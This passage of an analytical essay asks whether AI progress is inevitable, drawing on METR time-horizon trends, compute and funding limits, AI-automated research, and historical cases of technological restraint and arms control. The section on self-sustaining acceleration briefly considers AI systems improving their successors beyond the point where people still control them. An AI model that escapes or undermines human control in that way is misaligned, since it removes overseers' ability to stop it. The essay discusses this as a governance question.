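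### What METR's trend assumes

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produces the most frequently cited trend line for AI progress. It gives models tasks that skilled people have also attempted, and calculates each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people if the model succeeds at it 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

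The growth rate of METR's AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

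Equal steps on the graph may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes it harder to read the line as a steady natural process, but it doesn't show that progress has been slow, because models passed the easier range below 30 minutes long ago.

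METR's graph plots AI models' ability against the date, but the improvement it shows depended on companies using more compute, hiring more researchers and paying for more experiments during those years. Extending the line assumes that those inputs will keep growing or that something else will take their place.

*From AGI to ASI* estimates that the compute a dollar buys multiplies by about 1.5 each year. If the compute used in the largest training runs multiplies by 4 each year, spending on them has to multiply by about 2.7. At that rate, if the largest run costs $1 billion today, the largest run in five years would cost about $135 billion.

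Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to time horizons if compute grew more slowly. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. A model's horizon depends on its effective compute. In two families of models, each trained with similar methods at several sizes, ten times the compute gave a horizon roughly three times as long.
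2. Researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute. Slower growth in compute therefore means slower progress in algorithms.
3. If both sources of progress depend on compute in this way, horizons grow in proportion to compute on a logarithmic scale. Halve the growth rate of one and you halve the growth rate of the other.

Suppose compute growth slows from 4 times a year to 2 times a year, which halves the growth rate on a logarithmic scale. METR's doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to 7.2. Increasing the time horizon from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, takes a little over six doublings. That would take about 22 months at the present pace and about 45 months at the slower one.

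Whitfill and colleagues also made a forecast based on OpenAI's own spending plans, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. It predicted month-long horizons in 2033 instead of 2029. Models have since improved faster than either version assumed, so both dates are probably too late, but the gap between them still shows how sensitive the trend could be to a company's budget. When they counted research staff as a separate input, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

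The model's main weakness is its assumption that experiments limit progress and researchers' labour does not. This rules out from the start the possibility that AI systems doing research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration.

### Loans, power lines and chips

Companies increasingly borrow the money for compute. Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026 (*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The Bank of England warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected. If lenders lost confidence, compute growth would slow even if no government chose to slow it.

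Data centres also need electricity. The International Energy Agency expects their use to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centres than the grid can currently support. Officials can approve new power lines faster or refuse them, but building them takes time even when the government is eager.

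AI progress depends on borrowing and power supply, which is good evidence against a law of progress that operates whatever people do, but weaker evidence that anyone is in control. Thousands of lenders and local officials influence the pace without intending to set it, and MacKenzie and Wajcman warned against assuming that a process can be steered because society shapes it.

Chip controls are a more deliberate choice. Chinese companies had been using advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which let them avoid American limits on exports to China. On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese laboratory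 Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

This is an expectation about a rule only weeks old, and a company may exaggerate the harm from a rule it dislikes. But if it is roughly right, one government can halve the pace of a leading laboratory in another country. On the autonomy test, the rule changes *when* Moonshot can build a model and perhaps *in whose hands* the best models are. This isn't evidence that the world would go without the capability, since American companies face no such limit.

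Moonshot also chose to remove material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

The removal shows that developers can shape a capability, but also that leaving one out is hard. The score still rose by 48 points with the removal, compared with the 57.5 it would have risen without it. Apparently, a model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at hacking, even if nobody tries to teach it. Moonshot could have held back the whole model, but that would have meant giving up the abilities it wanted to sell. Developers may therefore be able to make small changes to the form AI takes without giving up much, but have to sacrifice far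 more to make thorough ones.

### More code than software

Even where a capability exists, its results depend on how people use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). People still have to decide what to build, check it and find users who want it. The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that putting a capability to use takes longer than inventing it.

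Real work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's. Test tasks have clear instructions and checkable answers, which most work lacks.

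These gaps count against the claim about effects more than the claim about development. They would matter less for development if AI could also do the deciding and checking, and companies are trying hardest to achieve that in AI research.

### When AI does the research

Critics who say that people make technology can explain Moore's law by pointing out that human engineers designed every new chip. But if AI systems do most of the research that produces the next AI systems, progress could continue without more money or more researchers. It would then be self-driven in a sense that older work in STS never had to consider, because technologies such as the bicycle did not help to design their successors.

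METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

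AI's share of the acceleration is much less certain than the acceleration itself. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check why METR credits AI rather than, for example, a one-off improvement in training methods.

To double the overall pace of AI progress, AI has to make researchers much more than twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that better algorithms are only one source of progress. If growth in compute normally supplies half of progress and has not sped up, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so tripling the pace of discovery takes more than three times the labour. Cotra roughly estimates that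 AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) reports that progress has roughly doubled even though only labour growth has accelerated, not compute growth. This counts against the strict version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, because extra labour would have made little difference if experiments were the only bottleneck. Davidson still thinks a shortage of compute could slow progress later, partly because some new algorithms may work well only at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer. Davidson calls a self-sustaining acceleration "far from inevitable".

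Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asked what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. The obstacle is that easy ideas run out, so each improvement takes more research than the last. Two conditions have to hold:

- **Efficiency.** Whenever the total research ever done doubles, the amount of AI labour that the same chips can supply has to more than double. Otherwise AI can do more kinds of task, but there are too few copies of it to do them all well.
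- **Capability.** AI also has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Otherwise those tasks hold everything up. With Tadepalli's figures, if AI could do half the tasks in AI research, even an unlimited supply of it would raise output to only about six times what the human staff could produce alone.

Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that has to be above 1. The estimated return is 3.45 for capability but 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval for efficiency from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that allowed for this uncertainty, a self-sustaining acceleration occurred 49% of the time. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so the true chance may be lower.

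A probability of about 50% is far from the certainty of a law of nature, but it is also far too high to dismiss the possibility on the grounds that people make technology.

### What people would still supply

AI progress still depends partly on human judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks with answers a computer can check, but a good choice of research direction may take months to show results. This could delay full automation, but Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so it would be risky to rely on human judgement staying essential.

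The other inputs are physical. Tadepalli's model holds the number of chips fixed, but it still needs chips, and people have to keep the data centre running, pay for its electricity and let the AI work on its successor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects that rapid self-improvement would probably kill everyone, but still writes that "the labs could choose to stop."

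A self-sustaining acceleration would change the kind of choice people have. At present, companies have to keep finding more money for progress to stay on trend, so nervous lenders or a late grid connection could slow it. If the acceleration sustained itself, capability would still climb even if spending stayed flat. Increasing investment and holding it flat might then lead to nearly the same trajectory, so progress would look autonomous to anyone who compared only those two policies. Switching the system off would still lead to a very different trajectory, provided that the people in charge acted while they still controlled it.

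## Technologies that societies refused, limited or failed to stop

The people running a self-improving AI system could switch it off, but they would give up something extremely valuable. People have left many possible technologies unbuilt, so it is false, if taken literally, that "technology happens because it is possible", as Sam Altman told the New York Times in 2019 in a remark quoted by the AI newsletter Obsolete. It is harder to say whether people have ever left a technology unbuilt when it would have given its builder a large advantage.

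Seven cases help to answer this. In each, it matters what people gave up, whether they could get much the same thing another way, whether anyone could detect a breach, who decided, and whether the limit lasted.

### The supersonic airliner

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner that would beat Concorde, which Britain and France were developing. Boeing's design was meant to fly at 2.7 times the speed of sound, and the government paid most of the development cost. Opponents objected to the expense and to sonic booms, the shock waves that reach the ground beneath a supersonic aircraft. During six months of 1964, the government produced 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City, and about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with them.

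Congress stopped the funding in March 1971, when the Senate voted 51 to 46 against it. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land to protect the public from sonic booms, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond explains in *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026).

Americans gave up the chance to save a few hours on long journeys and a possible lead in aircraft manufacturing. Ordinary jets were a good substitute, and nobody could break the ban secretly because sonic booms are loud. Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 of the aircraft entered airline service and they never repaid their development costs, so the United States probably lost little. However, the ban was one reason supersonic travel was so unprofitable, since Concorde could not fly at full speed between New York and Los Angeles.

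The 53-year-old overland ban may soon end. President Trump ordered its repeal in June 2025, and the FAA proposed a replacement in July 2026. The agency hopes to finalise that rule and a second one on noise by mid-2027, according to the FAA's *Supersonic Flight*. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that an aircraft could fly faster than sound over land if its boom raised air pressure at the surface by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom raised it by about 2. The government would therefore lift the ban on speed but still restrict the noise that led to it.

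### Cloning and embryo editing

Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Four years later, *Wired* predicted on its cover that somebody would clone a human within 12 months. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that the article followed a group of rogue scientists who all said they were close to doing it. Almost 26 years after that cover, nobody has produced evidence of a cloned baby.

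Cloning could give some infertile people a genetically related child, but fertility treatment with donated eggs or sperm meets most of the same need. Britain and many other countries banned reproductive cloning. The United States never passed a federal ban, and the United Nations' 2005 declaration against human cloning is not binding. Clones are also difficult to detect, because a DNA test would identify one only if officials knew which child and adult to compare.

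The limit on human cloning has depended heavily on doctors and scientists refusing to try it, and they had a strong practical reason to refuse. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. When Chinese researchers cloned macaques in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies. A fertility clinic with results like these would harm many women and children, so the case doesn't show how well the norm would hold if cloning were safe.

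Embryo editing may provide that test. It changes an embryo's genes, and the child can pass the change on to descendants. The world learned of a breach in November 2018 because the Chinese scientist He Jiankui himself announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A third child followed, and a Chinese court sentenced the scientist to three years in prison.

Undark (2026) names three start-ups that have since considered editing embryos for pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. The first two have closed, citing money problems and internal conflict, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. A journalist who investigated Preventive told KQED that the company has looked for somewhere outside the United States to do its research, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal.

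Many scientists still want to wait. Researchers at Columbia University who edited human embryos warned that clinical use "remains premature", according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) argue against any use for at least ten years, because safety is unproven and few patients need it. South Africa's ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, withdrew it in 2025 after objections, and began a wider consultation in October 2026 (Wits University, *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing*, 2026). No country has made embryo editing a routine treatment, but the limit is less secure than the one on cloning.

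### Genetically modified crops

American farmers began planting genetically modified soybeans and maize on a large scale in 1996, and more than 90% of both US crops are now modified. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and since 2015 it has let member states ban cultivation. Seventeen countries did so throughout their territory. One modified maize, which resists an insect pest, is still grown commercially in the EU, mostly in Spain.

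By refusing to grow genetically modified crops, Europeans gave up a moderate advantage. In 2014, Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and found that these crops had raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68% on average, with larger gains in developing countries than in rich ones. European farmers could use conventional seed and pesticides instead, and they could still feed their animals on imported soya, most of it genetically modified.

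Inspectors can usually find an inserted gene with a DNA test, but small gene edits are harder to detect because they may look exactly like natural mutations. In 2018 the EU's highest court still ruled that gene-edited crops fell under the strict rules for genetically modified ones. Negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed in December 2025 to exempt many plants whose edits conventional breeding could also have produced. The exemption will take effect two years after the law enters into force, so the old rules still apply in 2026.

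This limit has held for nearly three decades on cultivation, but not on imports, and the EU is now relaxing it for the products that are hardest to detect. It shows that two rich economies can maintain opposite policies on the same technology for a long time when neither policy is ruinous.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and his warning described what might happen without action. People often quote it as a failed prediction, although it was conditional and governments then acted to change the outcome.

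Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. If that count includes the nine, 71% to 76% of these states do not have the bomb today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

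No conventional weapon can do what a nuclear weapon does, but many states had a political substitute. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could rely on American nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Sweden had no such written guarantee but still gave up its nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s. States without the bomb have accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the treaty contains the commitments, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states keep them.

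Checks on the spread of nuclear weapons have not always worked. Inspectors missed much of Iraq's programme before the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Some states have enforced the limit with air strikes, as Israel did in Iraq and Syria, and as Israel and the United States did in Iran in 2025.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 was more ambitious but was never adopted. It would have given an international organisation control of fissionable material and a monopoly of dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what researchers have learned from comparing AI with nuclear technology, includes the lesson that rivals will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's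 lead.

Governments failed to prevent the development of nuclear weapons but did much to limit their spread. Even this achievement looks less secure in 2026, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling them. The United States gave up fairly little, because biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, can infect the attacker's own side, and were a less reliable way to threaten mass destruction than the nuclear weapons it already had.

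Soviet leaders evidently thought biological weapons were worth more. They signed the convention and then expanded their programme in secret, eventually employing tens of thousands of people to work on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

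*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the convention has no formal verification system. Making vaccines requires much of the same equipment as making weapons, so violations would have been hard to detect even with inspections.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest example of a state cheating on a limit that others kept. Because the programme was secret, it could not deter an enemy. The Soviet Union could have legally left the Biological Weapons Convention with three months' notice. No party has ever done so, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The convention now has 189 parties. The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violating it, and Russia makes similar accusations against the United States.

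### Blinding lasers

By the mid-1990s, armies could make portable lasers that would permanently blind soldiers at a distance. A Chinese company offered one for sale in 1995, and the US Army was developing another. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned for a ban, and in October 1995 governments adopted a protocol that prohibits lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The United States cancelled its weapon the same month. The protocol took effect in 1998, and more than 100 states have joined.

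This ban came before any army had used such lasers widely, so no army had to give up a weapon its troops relied on. Armies can still shoot enemy soldiers, and they can still use lasers to find targets, destroy drones or dazzle people temporarily. A dazzling laser can cause permanent damage at short range, which makes it difficult to prove what a weapon was designed for. But blinding large numbers of soldiers would be hard to hide, and no army is known to have done it with lasers. The ban still holds in 2026, though armies have never had much reason to break it.

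### Strong encryption

The United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In the early 1990s they could easily get permission only for products with short keys, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In January 1997 a graduate student using about 250 computers tried enough of them to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, times as many possible values, which is too many to search this way.

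In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Its supporters later printed the source code as a book, because US export rules treated books differently from software, and people overseas scanned the pages. The government promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while keeping a spare key for officials, but few people bought it. President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, and the government dropped most of the remaining export limits in 2000.

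Safe online shopping and banking depend on strong encryption, and nothing else could do the same job. Copying software costs almost nothing, and officials could not search every network connection. The decision-makers also disagreed, because intelligence agencies wanted weak encryption abroad while software companies wanted to sell strong products there. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize write that the controls on encryption collapsed within five years. They also write that the government prosecuted developers, but the government investigated Zimmermann for about three years and never charged him.

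The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats the same case as a precedent for restricting research, because the munitions rules held back the private development and use of cryptography until 1996. Both readings are partly right. Academic researchers published the basic ideas of public-key encryption in 1976, so the rules may have delayed its wide use abroad by many years. But the rules collapsed once ordinary people wanted encryption and could download it. In 2026 billions of people have strong encryption on their phones, although governments still press companies for access.

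### The seven cases side by side

| Case | What people gave up | Substitute | Detecting a breach | Who decided | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US supersonic airliner | Faster travel, possible industrial lead | Ordinary jets | Very easy | Congress, FAA | Overland ban holds, repeal proposed |
| Human cloning | A genetic copy of a person | Other fertility treatment | Hard without a DNA test | National governments, scientists | Holds; embryo editing under pressure |
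| Modified crops in the EU | Moderate gains for farmers | Other seed, imports | Easy for inserted genes, hard for small edits | EU and national governments | Holds for most cultivation, easing for gene editing |
| Nuclear weapons | A decisive weapon | An ally's weapons, for some | Fairly easy, with failures | Each state, under pressure from the great powers | Nine states have them |
| Biological weapons | A weapon of uncertain value | Nuclear weapons, for some | Very hard | National governments | Treaty holds, after massive Soviet cheating |
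| Blinding lasers | A minor weapon | Many other weapons | Moderately hard | National governments | Holds |
| Strong encryption | Secure communication for foreign customers | None | Almost impossible | US government | Failed by 2000 |

With so few cases, it is difficult to separate how a technology's advantage and its detectability affect attempts to control it. Encryption was extremely useful and almost impossible to track, so either fact could explain why control failed. Nuclear weapons are more informative because they give a very large advantage but require materials that inspectors can often find, and control partly succeeded. This single case suggests that a large advantage is not enough by itself to make control fail.

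### How researchers chose their examples

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases in which an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor, such as risks to other people. The group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three: geoengineering, nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers.

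AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that cooling the planet by putting reflective particles in the stratosphere would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No large country does it. Most climate scientists have opposed research into it, which makes funding scarce, and environmental groups have stopped some experiments. Opponents then point to the lack of evidence that it is safe, but that evidence is missing partly because experiments were blocked.

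Nuclear power shows a similar feedback loop. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains that reactors became cheaper at first as the industry built more of them. From about 1970, public opposition and regulation reduced the number built, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. The high cost then became another reason not to build. Limits on use can therefore slow a technology's development for decades.

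Regulators also have an incentive to be cautious. They take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well, and nobody holds them responsible for benefits that never arrive. AI Impacts thinks this helps explain why ethics boards could keep vaccine companies from running challenge trials early in the Covid pandemic, although a faster vaccine might have saved many thousands of lives.

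These cases show that norms and regulators can block something of great value to society. But AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear who could have profited from that value, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. A vaccine company would not have earned the trillions of dollars that a shorter pandemic might have saved. Its potential gain was perhaps closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

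The study can show that restraint happens and how it works, but not how often attempts at restraint succeed, because the researchers looked specifically for technologies that had been resisted. They gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, and then picked promising ones. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering, modified crops and several kinds of weapons as plausible further cases that nobody in the project has investigated.

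Maas's survey is much wider. In a LessWrong comment, Maas mentioned about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still needed a lot of investigation. The cases in *Paths Untaken* include radiological "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, and the physicist Edward Teller's proposal for a 10-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Maas argues that historians probably undercount restraint because cancelled plans are less memorable than new weapons. People may also assume that a state dropped a project because it could never have worked, when the reason was fear, cost or a treaty.

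This is a good point about memory, but the list has the opposite bias because Maas searched for cases of restraint. Nobody has counted how many serious decisions the world has made about risky and tempting technologies, so the list can't show how common restraint is. Its 160 cases would be 80% of 200 decisions but less than 1% of 20,000.

Several entries in Maas's list are weak examples of sacrifice. One is Project West Ford, an American plan to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit. The military did release the needles in 1963, and communications satellites soon made them unnecessary. Nuclear-powered aircraft were heavy, expensive and dangerous to their crews. Maas accepts that the reasons for restraint are often hard to separate, and that states sometimes stopped because a project seemed unworkable or redundant. He finds only "a few cases" in which they seem to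 have stopped out of concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public opinion. Those cases are the most relevant to AI, so the list would be more useful if somebody sorted it by motive and by how much each country thought it was giving up.

*The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, a version of the essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should become only "slightly more optimistic" about restraint, which is a reasonable conclusion from this evidence.

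### Testing the reply about unique advantages

Mechanize's founders can set aside nearly all these cases, including the supersonic airliner, crops, cloning and blinding lasers, because they count only technologies with quick, overwhelming advantages and no good substitute. Drago objects that this makes their claim unfalsifiable, but that objection no longer holds if the test for which technologies count uses what informed people believed when they made the decision, rather than how things turned out.

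By that standard, many of the exclusions are fair. Supporters of the American airliner hoped for hundreds of sales, but no serious observer thought a country without one would collapse or lose a war. The generals who gave up blinding lasers expected to fight about as well without them. A theory about overwhelming advantages shouldn't have to explain such cases.

Geoengineering is a harder case because it would be cheap and would cool the planet faster than anything else could. But the country that paid for it would also cool its rivals' territory. If competition makes restraint fail, as Dafoe's mechanism implies, the technology has to offer an advantage over rivals. This gives Mechanize's founders a principled reason to exclude geoengineering and early vaccine trials from their rule, though they would have to add the words "over rivals" to it.

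Biological weapons are not clear evidence for either side, because American leaders gave them up while Soviet leaders thought them worth an enormous secret effort. If the Soviet judgement was right, the United States refused a large military advantage without suffering for it, but if the American judgement was right, the advantage was never decisive.

Barnett and Mechanize's other founders chose the two remaining examples, nuclear weapons and encryption, as supporting evidence. Their claim that humanity could not forgo nuclear weapons is correct so far. But they expect the same with AI because, they argue, any nation that chooses not to adopt it "will quickly fall far behind". That did not happen to nations without nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan became two of the richest countries in the world without them.

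Mechanize's founders could reply that allies protected those countries, so the advantage of building their own bombs was smaller than it looked. That is true, but it shows that an alliance can substitute for a weapon that seems to have no substitute. Whether a technology is unique therefore depends partly on politics, just as it depended partly on early funding for renewable energy. The rule would be easier to defend if it covered only technologies that remain unique after governments have done what they can to provide alternatives, but it would then be much harder to apply to AI in advance.

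In the essay's failed cases, the technology offered large advantages, and somebody tried to deny it to others while keeping it for themselves. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery while using it at home. The United States tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners while its own government used it. Catholic monarchs censored the press but printed books themselves. These cases don't show whether rivals can agree to go without a technology. The conventions on biological weapons and blinding lasers and the Baruch Plan were attempts at such agreements, but their results were mixed and less was at stake than there would be with AI.

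Even if the examples were relevant, there would be too few of them for the word "inevitable". Barnett and colleagues name only four failures, counting nuclear weapons. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance that a pattern continues. After *n* failures and no successes, it gives

P(next attempt fails) = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

With *n* = 4, the chance is 5/6, or about 83%. This estimate is biased in Mechanize's favor because it treats the four as a random sample and as complete failures, and they are neither. Even an 83% chance would be a good reason to expect trouble with a ban, but not to call one hopeless.

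Limiting the claim to technologies with unique advantages therefore fairly describes where restraint is most difficult. The limit does not explain away every counterexample if people decide which technologies it covers before they know the outcome, and a lasting agreement by the major powers to forgo a decisive weapon would clearly refute the claim. But the exclusions leave hardly any cases, and those support the claim by Mechanize's founders with much less than certainty.

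### Where AI resembles the successes and the failures

Maas thinks AI mostly lacks the features that made it easier for states to give up past technologies unilaterally. This was easier if a technology would take many years to pay off and had no profitable uses along the way, if one institution controlled it, or if the public disliked it. AI companies sell each new model as they go, and many institutions are developing the technology. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that policymakers face far more pressure to allow AI than they did with nuclear reactors, because a company can train and sell an AI system within about a year.

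Norms against AI research may also have come too late. According to AI Impacts, climate scientists could discourage research into geoengineering because the field barely existed, but many people already have careers in AI. The group also notes that anyone can recognise a half-built nuclear power station, whereas a data centre training a powerful AI may look much like one updating a search engine. It compared the value at stake in its case studies with AI funding of about $100 billion a year, but AI spending has since grown far beyond that.

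Experience with arms control gives another reason for pessimism. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that inspections often fail because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help an enemy plan an attack. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that this trade-off is worse when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy. Both are true of AI, so *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

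*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further and calls it "structurally impossible" to restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI. It contrasts AI with uranium, which inspectors can test for enrichment. This objection applies mainly to rules that depend on the user's purpose. A limit on how powerful any AI system may be would apply to companies and armies alike, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart. But people would also have to give up civilian benefits.

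Whether AI is more like encryption or uranium depends on which part of it governments try to control. A finished model is software, so anyone who steals it can copy it as easily as PGP. The chips needed to train the largest models are physical objects that very few companies can make. *An International Agreement* relies on this concentration of chip production to make monitoring feasible, and *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan to gather large clusters of chips in monitored data centres. In this respect AI is more like nuclear weapons than *The Tragedy of Productivity* suggests when it lists AI as "unobservable". The resemblance weakens as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips.

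Counting chips also tells inspectors less than measuring uranium's enrichment, which indicates fairly well what somebody could do with the material. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement can reveal a harmful AI system before it does harm. Inspectors could confirm how much compute a company had used and still not know whether the resulting system was dangerous.

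Limits on AI may also have to meet a higher standard of success. Two nuclear power stations carry roughly twice the risk of one, so a country that builds half as many roughly halves the risk. But AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system may endanger the whole world. Nine states have nuclear weapons rather than the 15 or 20 Kennedy warned of, a partial success that humanity has survived for decades. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single uncontrolled system would mean that limits on AI had failed completely.

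## Whether rivals can slow AI down, and whether calling it inevitable matters

If a single uncontrolled system could be fatal, a limit on AI protects people only if every capable rival follows it. Each rival's decision depends on what it could gain by breaking the limit and what it expects the others to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, distinguishes two kinds of race that people often confuse when they argue about AI.

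### Two kinds of race

Suppose two powers, A and B, can each race to build a very powerful AI or hold back. The table reuses some invented values from the discussion of competition. A power loses 100 from holding back while its rival builds, gains 10 from being the only builder, and loses 30 from building. Each cell lists A's result first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −100, −20 |
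| A races | −20, −100 | −30, −30 |

If B holds back, A does best to hold back too, because 0 is better than −20, so mutual restraint is stable as long as each side trusts the other. But if B races, A does best to race, because −30 is better than −100. A race is therefore also stable, even though it leaves both sides worse off. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to chase a hare.

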